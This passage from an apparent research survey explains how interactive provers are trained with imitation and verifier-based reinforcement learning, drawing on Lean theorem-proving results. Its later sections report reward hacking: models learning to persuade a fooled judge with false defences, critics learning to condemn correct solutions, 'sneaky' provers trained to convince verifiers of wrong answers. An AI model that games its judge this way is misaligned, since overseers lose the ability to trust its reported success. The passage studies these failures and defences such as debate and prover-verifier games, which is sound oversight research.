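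Lean would be a good place to run the missing test because it already checks the model's proof file after every edit in *daVinci-Prover* (2026), as in h1. Researchers could save files that a student had left broken and ask a stronger prover for the next edit. They could then train one copy of the student on these corrections and another on the same number of edits from the stronger prover's own runs, tuning each separately. A third copy could learn from takeovers, with Lean confirming that each ended in a valid proof.

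The same test would be harder to run on arguments in ordinary language, because no compiler can check whether a correction worked. The researchers would have to rely on a judge both to select the training examples and to measure the improvement.

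## What does reinforcement learning against a verifier add?

Expert correction requires someone who knows what to do after each of the model's turns. A developer with the verifier's code doesn't need that person, because they can run the code to check which of the model's own defences succeed. Amit and colleagues' second training method, *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF), relies on this check. It needs questions and the verifier's code, but no transcripts from an honest prover.

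### How the method works

Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a question and let the model write an answer.
2. Run the verifier's code to get a query, let the model reply, and repeat until the last round.
3. If the verifier rejects, leave the model's parameters as they are.
4. If the verifier accepts, compute the gradient of log α for every token the model wrote, with α defined as in Transcript Learning, and move the parameters in the direction of the sum.

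For an accepted exchange with n model tokens, the update is

θ ← θ + λ · (∇log α₁ + ∇log α₂ + … + ∇log αₙ).

The update is the same as in Transcript Learning, except that it omits the product of the α's and the model generates the transcripts. Rejected exchanges use little computation, since generating text takes less than computing gradients. The verifier can be any program, because the method never differentiates through it.

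Many developers now train language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's output. Amit and colleagues describe it as RLVF with an added penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

### Why it raises verifiability

For a single question, verifiability is the total probability of all the transcripts that the verifier would accept. Suppose a model writes accepted transcript A 10% of the time, accepted transcript B 30% of the time, and otherwise fails, so its verifiability is 40%. RLVF samples A in 10% of exchanges and adds ∇log P(A) each time, so A contributes 0.1 · ∇log P(A) to the average update. This equals ∇P(A), by the identity behind the Transcript Learning update. B likewise contributes ∇P(B), so the average update is ∇P(A) + ∇P(B), which is the gradient of verifiability.

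The verifier's random queries also affect how likely each transcript is. But once the history is fixed, the chance of a particular query doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. Amit and colleagues prove the general statement:

∇ver(θ) = E[Acc · (∇log α₁ + … + ∇log αₙ)],

where Acc is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects, and the average is over questions, queries and the model's own replies.

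RLVF follows the gradient of verifiability, whereas Transcript Learning follows the gradient of agreement. RLVF avoids the 1/k ceiling on agreement because it gives full credit for any defence the verifier accepts. It also doesn't require the model class to contain the expert's policy. In the earlier 50-turn example, verifiability ranks policies A and B correctly, while cloning ranks the one that fails more often higher.

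RLVF also trains the model on the right histories, because the model continues from its own earlier turns and so practices responding after its own mistakes. When the model slips and recovers, RLVF makes the slip more likely, along with the replies that repaired it. But slips can still become rarer overall. If the model slips half the time at some turn, and the verifier accepts 90% of exchanges without the slip and 30% of exchanges with it, RLVF reinforces the correct turn three times as often as the slip. The two options compete for the same probability, so on average the slip becomes less likely. In sum-check, the verifier accepts almost no exchange that contains a slip, so RLVF can teach a model to avoid slips but very little about what to do after one.

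The discussion so far concerns only the direction of each training step. Amit and colleagues give no convergence theorem for RLVF, so training is not guaranteed to end at a model with high verifiability. They note that RLVF is a case of the *policy gradient* method, whose convergence is a difficult research topic, and leave the analysis to future work.

### Finding the first success

A model trained with RLVF learns nothing until the verifier accepts one of its exchanges. In an exchange of 20 rounds where every reply has to be good, a model that gets each one right half the time succeeds with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million exchanges. At 95% per round, it succeeds 36% of the time.

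The last column of the table applies to GRPO and similar methods. GRPO scores each attempt in a group by its *advantage*, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

| Chance of a good reply in each round | Accepted exchanges | Groups of 24 with at least one acceptance |
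|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1 in 44,000 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 24% |
| 90% | 12% | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | Nearly all |
| 99% | 82% | Nearly all |

If the chance of a good reply in each of 20 rounds is p, verifiability is p²⁰, and its slope is 20 · p¹⁹. The slope is about 200,000 times smaller at p = 50% than at 95%, so a learner starting at 50% would barely improve even if it could compute the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

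This is why imitation usually comes first. Amit and colleagues suggest using Transcript Learning until the model has some verifiability, then using RLVF to increase it. Cloning doesn't have to produce a reliable prover for this to work. A model that gets 90% of its replies right is a poor prover over 20 rounds, but it succeeds often enough to learn from. Errors also compound less when the model can repair them, as in Lean, because one bad reply no longer makes the whole exchange fail.

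Rejections are hard to learn from too. If each reply has a 95% chance of being good, a rejected 20-round exchange contains on average about 1.6 bad replies and 18.4 good ones, and the verdict doesn't identify the bad ones. RLVF doesn't use these exchanges. GRPO makes all 20 replies less likely, and it takes many exchanges for the penalties on good replies to average out.

### A month of training on greatest common divisors

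Amit and colleagues tried RLVF on the small transformer that had learned to prove greatest common divisors from transcripts. They give three different accounts of the result:

| Where | Verifiability before | Verifiability after |
|---|---|---|
| Results table | 60.3% | 78.3% |
| Main text | 40% | 79.3% |
| Caption of the learning curve | 48% | Not stated |

They ran RLVF only once, so all three presumably describe the same run. That run ended at 78% or 79%, but the gain could be anything from 18 to 39 percentage points. In the results table, the share of correct answers rose only from 98.8% to 98.9%, so nearly all the improvement was in the proofs.

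The RLVF run took about four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for Transcript Learning, and lasted a month and four days on a single GPU. That is roughly 650 times as long as a training run on annotated transcripts, which took about 75 minutes on the same machine. Annotation also led to higher verifiability than RLVF, at 96.0%.

The verifier accepted at least 40% of the model's proofs from the start, so finding a first success can't have been the obstacle. More likely, most updates reinforced proofs the model could already write. On the remaining questions, it may almost never have found the exact coefficients. Annotation addresses that problem directly, but it requires a program that can write out the steps. Since this task has only one round, the experiment can't show whether RLVF helps a model recover over several turns.

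### Training with compiler feedback

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a multi-turn test in Lean. It started from two existing 7-billion-parameter provers, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, neither of which could use Lean's error messages.

Training began with imitation. Ji and colleagues collected failed proofs from the two models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite them using Lean's error messages, and kept the rewrites that Lean accepted. These rewrites and the proofs that had succeeded on the first try made up about 7,000 examples. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote a proof, received Lean's response and had one chance to revise. The reward depended mainly on whether Lean accepted the result. The model made 24 attempts at each problem. Ji and colleagues used only problems that it had solved in one to four of eight trial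 attempts, so that most groups of 24 would contain both successes and failures.

On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, the share solved within 128 attempts rose from 67.2% to 70.4% for the Kimina model and from 76.2% to 78.2% for the DeepSeek model. Those gains of 3.2 and 2.0 points correspond to about eight and five problems. Results with 32 attempts give a better idea of where the gains came from:

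| Training | Kimina | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without feedback | 65.5% | 75.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with feedback: first proof only | 64.7% | 75.4% |
| The same model after one correction | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The trained models' first proofs were hardly better than before training, so most of the improvement came from revising them. A revision is an extra attempt, so the last row has an advantage. Even so, 68.4% is higher than the 67.2% that the original Kimina model reached with 128 attempts.

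The comparison can't settle whether imitation or reinforcement learning taught the models to revise, because the version with feedback had also trained on Claude's corrections and there is no score for a model that stopped after that stage. Ji and colleagues also found that the stronger starting model benefited much less. On ProverBench, a collection of competition and textbook problems, the DeepSeek version solved 48.7% within 128 attempts, down from 50.8%. They suggest that it had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and that few problems of suitable difficulty remained.

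### Why one team avoided multi-turn training

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, wanted their models to revise proofs, but set multi-turn reinforcement learning aside after some early attempts, partly because exchanges that finish at different times are hard to generate efficiently. They also thought the method's effectiveness and efficiency still needed to be shown. They considered letting the model call Lean as a tool while writing, but judged the calling format too demanding for relatively small models working with long Lean files.

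Their substitute splits a two-turn exchange into two tasks. For half of the training inputs, the model writes a complete proof. For the other half, it receives a theorem, a failed proof and Lean's error message, and corrects the proof. Lean scores each output on its own, so the model never has to produce both turns of the same exchange during training.

The failed proofs came from the model as it was after supervised training, so they are much closer to its own mistakes than planted errors would be. But they don't change as reinforcement learning changes the model, so they can go out of date like the ones Kumar and colleagues used. The training also covers only the first correction, although the finished model makes two or more.

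The method still worked well. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 88.1% of miniF2F within 32 attempts, and 90.4% when each attempt could include two corrections. On PutnamBench, corrections raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 57. With a longer context and up to five corrections, the model reached 92.7% on miniF2F, slightly above its 92.2% with 8,192 attempts and no corrections. Scores fell considerably when the researchers removed Lean's error messages. These results are from 2025, before h1 solved nearly all of PutnamBench.

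Lin and colleagues also compared the model at 60, 80 and 90 steps of reinforcement learning, which comes closer than the Leanabell experiment to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. Success on a single attempt kept rising, with and without corrections. Success within 32 attempts levelled off for complete proofs but kept rising when the model could correct itself. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortage of good correction examples in the supervised stage, which would mean that reinforcement learning adds most where good demonstrations were scarcest.

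More reinforcement learning can make a model's attempts more alike. Lin and colleagues noticed that late in training, success on a single attempt rose while success over 32 attempts fell. They reduced this effect by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from. The trade-off matters in Lean, where a developer can make many attempts and keep the one that works. Variety does not help a prover that gets only one attempt to convince a verifier, because its verifiability is its single-attempt success rate.

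### Rewarding single steps

A single verdict on a long proof is a blunt signal, and Lean can offer more. A Lean proof is a series of commands called *tactics*, and the compiler reports which of them fail. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, add this information to GRPO's usual reward for the whole proof:

- In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1.
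- In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05.
- The first faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1.

They subtract the group's success rate from each score and add the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token. That token usually names the command and so determines what kind of step follows.

If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives every token an advantage of about 1.73 in a successful proof and −0.58 in a failed one. If the third of five tactics causes a failure, then with the extra term the first tokens of the two valid tactics get −0.88 and those of the other three get −0.93. The valid tactics still receive nearly as large a penalty as the faulty ones.

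The experiment has a clean baseline. It starts from a prover called STP-Lean, which had learned from existing proofs, and every version continues with reinforcement learning on the same 10,000 problems. The scores are the percentages solved within 64 attempts, and ProofNet is a collection of undergraduate mathematics:

| Reward | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 19.1 |
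| Whole proof only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |

Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone added 1.2 points on miniF2F and nothing on ProofNet. Adding the tactic scores roughly doubled the gain on miniF2F but still produced none on ProofNet. With 32 attempts, the model trained on the combined reward beat the supervised model by 1.2 points on miniF2F and 1.4 on ProofNet. Scores typically varied by up to about one point between evaluations, so the advantage on miniF2F is probably real but small.

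Giving valid and faulty tactics in failed proofs the same penalty lowered three of the four scores by 0.5 to 1.0 points and raised the fourth by 0.6. Pinpointing the error therefore seems to explain only part of the benefit. Kim and Yun got worse miniF2F results when they spread the tactic score over all of a tactic's tokens, which suggests that concentrating the signal on the choice of command matters a lot.

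Ji and colleagues had less success with finer rewards. A plain success-or-failure reward gave 68.4%. A reward based on the number of tactics gave 69.2%, one for powerful automated tactics gave 68.0%, and one for progress towards the goal gave 67.2%. But they applied these finer rewards only to proofs that had already succeeded, so the rewards gave no information about where a failed proof went wrong.

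Kim and Yun's models write a complete proof in a single turn, so their steps are tactics within that turn. The rule that everything after the first error counts as wrong would suit sum-check, where no later reply can repair a false formula. A developer with enough compute to calculate the true formulas could mark the first bad message in the same way. The rule would be harmful in a multi-turn Lean session, because it would penalise the turn in which the model fixed its mistake.

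### Rewarding resemblance to an expert

A step can also earn a reward for resembling what an expert wrote. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, use this for problems so hard that the model's own attempts almost never succeed. They divide an expert's solution into steps and show the model the problem and the first few. The model reasons privately and then writes the next step. Its reward is

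2M / T,

where M is the amount of text in matching blocks and T is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's. GRPO then compares several attempts at the same step. The private reasoning doesn't affect the reward, so the model can develop its own way of reaching the expert's steps.

The method gives a graded signal even when no attempt is right, so learning doesn't have to wait for a first success. But the earlier steps in each history always come from the expert, as in behaviour cloning, so the model never practises continuing after its own mistakes.

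Similarity is also a poor guide where exactness matters. In the first sum-check example, the honest reply was 7u + 1 and the model sent 5u + 2. Both contain "u + ", so 8 of their 12 combined characters match, counting spaces, and the wrong reply scores 0.67. The correct formula written as 1 + 7u scores only 0.5.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics with final answers, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and about 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1:

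| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on solution outlines | 16.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 24.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 17.4 |
| Similarity rewards | 27.6 |
| Similarity rewards, then reinforcement learning | 28.3 |

Here, first fine-tuning the model to imitate a small set of difficult solutions damaged it, and reinforcement learning recovered little of the loss. Imitating first helps only if it leaves the model better at the task than before. Xie and colleagues' results on learning rates show that poor tuning can make supervised training look worse than it is.

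The advantage of similarity rewards is less certain than the averages suggest, because the averages include single attempts at competitions with only 30 problems each. In more reliable scores, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, similarity rewards beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the 2024 AIME by 13.2% to 11.1%, but did slightly worse on the 2025 AIME and AMC23. The method also depended on discarding groups whose rewards were nearly equal. Without that filter, its average was 24.7, almost the same as with no training.

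In software repair, a model trained with similarity rewards fixed 14.8% of issues when given the right files, compared with 8.4% for a supervised model built on the same base. The two models learned from different demonstrations, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

### How developers train the strongest provers

In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) describe training an open 119-billion-parameter model to translate research mathematics into Lean and prove it there. They report that most models for this work learn from whether Lean accepts or rejects their output. This signal is unreliable for translation because a model can earn full reward by proving a different theorem from the one in the text.

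Their reward has several levels instead. Code that Lean can't process scores 0.05, a complete proof of the wrong theorem scores 0.30, and an unfinished proof of the right one scores 0.50. Only a complete proof of the right theorem scores 0.90 or more. The model therefore gets credit for partial success, and an honest partial answer scores higher than a finished but irrelevant one.

The share of theorems that the system translated correctly within four attempts rose from 15.7% to 36.7%. Fine-tuning on matched pairs of ordinary and formal mathematics, reinforcement learning, and an automated search for better *harnesses* (the software that manages the model's tools and context) all contributed to the increase, so it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

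Less is public about the systems behind the best-known results. Jana and colleagues note that the formalization of Fermat's last theorem by Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes conjecture reportedly relied on internal models, which outsiders can't examine. The Fermat project took eleven days and six billion output tokens, and mathematicians supplied the formal statements to prove. The harness, the computing budget or human guidance could matter as much to success on that scale as any particular training method. h1's PutnamBench score, for instance, came from a harness built around an existing general model.

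## What changes when the judge can be fooled?

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at getting its defences accepted. If the verifier is sound, the model does this by giving more correct answers and defending them properly. But if the judge is a person or a learned model, it may also accept a persuasive false defence. Researchers can measure how often a judge accepts false defences, but the rate applies only to the provers they tested, and it can rise as a prover learns what convinces the judge.

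Some invented numbers show the consequences. A prover answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of its defences of correct answers. At first, the judge accepts 5% of its defences of wrong answers. After training, the prover answers no more questions correctly, but the judge accepts half of its false defences:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% |
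| False defences that the judge accepts | 5% | 50% |
| All defences that the judge accepts | 56% | 74% |
| Correct answers among those accepted | 96% | 73% |

A developer who sees only the verdicts would record an 18-point improvement.

Imitation copies whatever persuaded the judge in the recorded data. Out of 1,000 exchanges before training, this judge accepts 540 defences of true answers and 20 of false ones. If the developer trains on all the accepted transcripts, a model that copies them perfectly defends a false answer about 3.6% of the time. It reproduces the persuasive errors in the data, but imitation doesn't select for new ones. But if the developer keeps collecting and filtering the model's own transcripts, each round selects for persuasiveness again.

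When the judge can be fooled, reinforcement learning rewards whatever persuades it. If the model always gets a question wrong, a sound verifier would reject nearly every attempt, so the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO. A judge that accepts 5% of false defences has a 71% chance of accepting at least one in a group of 24. Training then makes that defence more likely, so the model learns to persuade from questions that are too hard for it.

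In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured this effect in single answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B judged its own answers without a reference solution, and training favoured the answers it accepted. The answer format suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient.

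Adding more judges gave little protection. Three models from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review worked far better. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when its instructions just told it to recompute the solution. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems itself, and the method offers much less protection when questions are too hard for the judge.

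### Training models to win debates

Debate could make a judge harder to fool, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's false claims. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two debaters read a short story and argued for opposing answers to a difficult comprehension question. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater made an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply.

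The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, which learned in two stages:

- *Imitation*: the model trained on recorded debates by people and by GPT-4. One side in each debate defended a wrong answer, so the model learned to argue for false answers as well as true ones.
- *Self-play*: the model debated a copy of itself. At each turn, the side in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. Each speech earned the judge's average final confidence in that side over all the endings that followed. Training then favoured the better speech of each pair, using a variant of a method called direct preference optimisation.

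After self-play, the debater beat the imitation-only version 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Arnesen and colleagues trained models for consultancy, the one-sided format, in the same way. Self-play also made the consultant more persuasive, with the judge siding with it about half the time, up from 36% after imitation, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

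Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 68% with consultancies. The opponent's replies explain little of this difference. The judge's accuracy was 75% when it read two consultancies side by side, one for each answer, and debates with one speech per side gave about the same accuracy as debates with two. Most of the benefit seems to come from seeing the case for both answers.

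An opponent may still have influenced what the models learned. Debaters nearly doubled how much they quoted from the story, whereas consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge much more consistently than the consultants' did, which suggests that the consultants partly learned the weaknesses of one particular judge.

The imitation-only version provides a baseline for measuring what self-play adds. Isolating the effect of imitation would require a comparison with the original Llama model. Two speeches are also too few to show whether errors build up over a long exchange.

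### Does a critic make verdicts more accurate?

A critic can improve the training reward only if it helps the judge distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any model. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and another copy of it acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

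The table shows the gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in which only the model that wrote the solution speaks. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
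| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The two smallest differences could be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish this explanation, but developers can test it before they train with a critic.

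In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Such errors reward false defences during training. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Carro and colleagues also tested debaters without training them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three speeches of up to 100 words about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate improved human judges' accuracy by 16 points but did not reliably help weaker models acting as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. No voting or discussion method significantly improved the accuracy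 of groups of language models.

Neither study trained its debaters, so neither can isolate the effect of imitation or show whether the gains would persist once debaters had learned to exploit the judge.

Rhetoric can sway human judges even when an opponent is present. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a six-turn debate about a detective story and choose the culprit. Some debates included rhetorical techniques that target known biases. These techniques shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language-model judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win also selects for arguments that sway the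 judge, over far more attempts.

### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training continues for many steps. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), the reward comes from the verdicts of a language model judge. *Reward hacking* means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's errors.

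A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the final answers. The judge did not change during training. The main debate format had two turns, a solution and a short critique. The judge then voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. A single model learned both roles through reinforcement learning.

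| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points but made a larger difference later in training, when it kept accuracy close to its peak. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after the peak even as its reward kept rising. This matters because a developer without reference answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

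Part of the difference could come from slower training, because the debate version used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver. In preliminary tests, training with a critic that did not learn worked no better than training without a critic, so the benefit may depend on training both roles together.

A smaller test, *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, found a similar benefit from a critic without any training. Accuracy fell when researchers chose the judge's preferred solution from up to 20 candidates. Adding a critic removed this effect, but the test used only ten programming problems.

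Critics can also exploit the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic soon won almost every exchange. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. In another experiment on competition mathematics, *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, the critic spoke last and learned to condemn correct solutions. The judge rejected more and more of them, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising, perhaps because a good solution still had a better chance of being accepted than a bad one. That experiment reports only one training run for each version.

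Kenton and colleagues' experiment does not isolate the effect of imitation either, because every version began with the same supervised model and continued with reinforcement learning. However, a solver instructed to give wrong answers began with much lower accuracy but reached a similar peak after training. Reinforcement learning can therefore overcome some bad starting behaviour, although an instruction is probably easier to override than a habit learned from many transcripts.

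### How an opponent changes the drift

In sum-check, only the prover's own replies can lead an exchange into situations the demonstrations don't cover. In a debate, the opponent can also do this, because it chooses its turns in response to the prover, and it benefits from doing so.

The imitation bound based on the model's first departure from the demonstrated behavior still holds if the model faces the same opponent as in the transcripts. It no longer holds against a new opponent, who can create an unfamiliar history before the model has made any mistake.

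Suppose one kind of objection appears in 1% of recorded debates, and the model mishandles it 30% of the time. Against the original opponent, the model fails this way in 0.3% of debates. If a new opponent learns to raise the objection every time, the model fails in 30% of debates, although it hasn't changed. A test on the recorded debates would still show a failure rate of 0.3%.

Expert correction has the same limitation if its histories come from an outdated opponent. Self-play keeps producing new histories as both sides change, but the debate experiments do not measure this form of drift. In Kenton and colleagues' main format, the solver finishes before the critic speaks, so the critic can't affect the solver's history. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters reply to each other, but the study measures the judge's accuracy, not how often debaters mishandle unfamiliar objections.

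An opponent can also interrupt drift by pointing out a mistake. Like the reminders in Serval's counting experiment, an objection to a wrong figure gives the prover a chance to correct it. If the prover's answer is correct and the rules allow a reply, the prover can withdraw the figure and continue. The objection also shows the judge where to look, which can help the judge reject a wrong answer.

Unlike Serval's reminders, the opponent's objection may be false. A false objection adds another error to the history, and a prover that accepts it will abandon a correct claim. The prover therefore needs examples of when to defend a claim as well as when to retract one.

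The evidence that critics help judges notice errors is stronger than the evidence that provers repair them afterwards. Elasky and colleagues found fewer false acceptances with a critic but no benefit from rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage from letting the solver reply in preliminary tests with their normal judge. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the reply helped the judge stay accurate and improved the solver's answers. Neither study reports how often a prover corrected a mistake after the critic had identified it.

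A judge can limit steering by asking some questions that don't depend on the conversation. In the schedule review that Zhang and colleagues use as an example, the organiser can ask follow-up questions as long as each round has a fixed chance of checking a randomly drawn requirement. If there are ten requirements and a 50% chance of a random draw, each round has at least a 5% chance of finding a conflict, whatever the prover said earlier. This protection only works for claims that can be broken down into definite checks, and many arguments can't be.

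### Training the judge as well

A learned judge also faces covariate shift, since training the prover changes the defences it has to assess. *Prover–verifier games* address this by training both models in turn. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the method to single solutions of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round has two stages:

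1. A small verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. A larger prover learns through reinforcement learning to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for convincing correct solutions. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for convincing incorrect ones.

The next verifier trains on solutions from all earlier rounds. This resembles DAgger, except that known answers replace the expert's labels. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. People with 45 seconds to check each solution also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work.

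The drawback was lower accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original system's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to give correct answers. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by training a solver only to answer correctly, then having a translator rewrite its solution in a form the verifier can check, while keeping the same answer.

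With models based on Llama 2 7B, the solver in Kim and Lee's experiment was 57.0% accurate on its own and 56.9% accurate after translation. Their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because its prover did not reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, so the experiment shows that translation barely changed accuracy, but not how much it improved legibility.

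There is less evidence for training the judge in exchanges with several turns. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a judge trained alongside its debaters, each of which made a single argument. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had lacked the coherence for several rounds. The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained without seeing the arguments stayed near 67%.

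*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tests a longer exchange, in which a prover repeatedly divides a claim into smaller claims, an estimator assigns each one a probability, and the prover chooses which to examine next. Both roles used a model with only 1 billion parameters. Although the theory behind the game favours honest play, training produced strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's ideal solution and what gradient-based training finds, but with such a small model, lack of ability could also explain the result.
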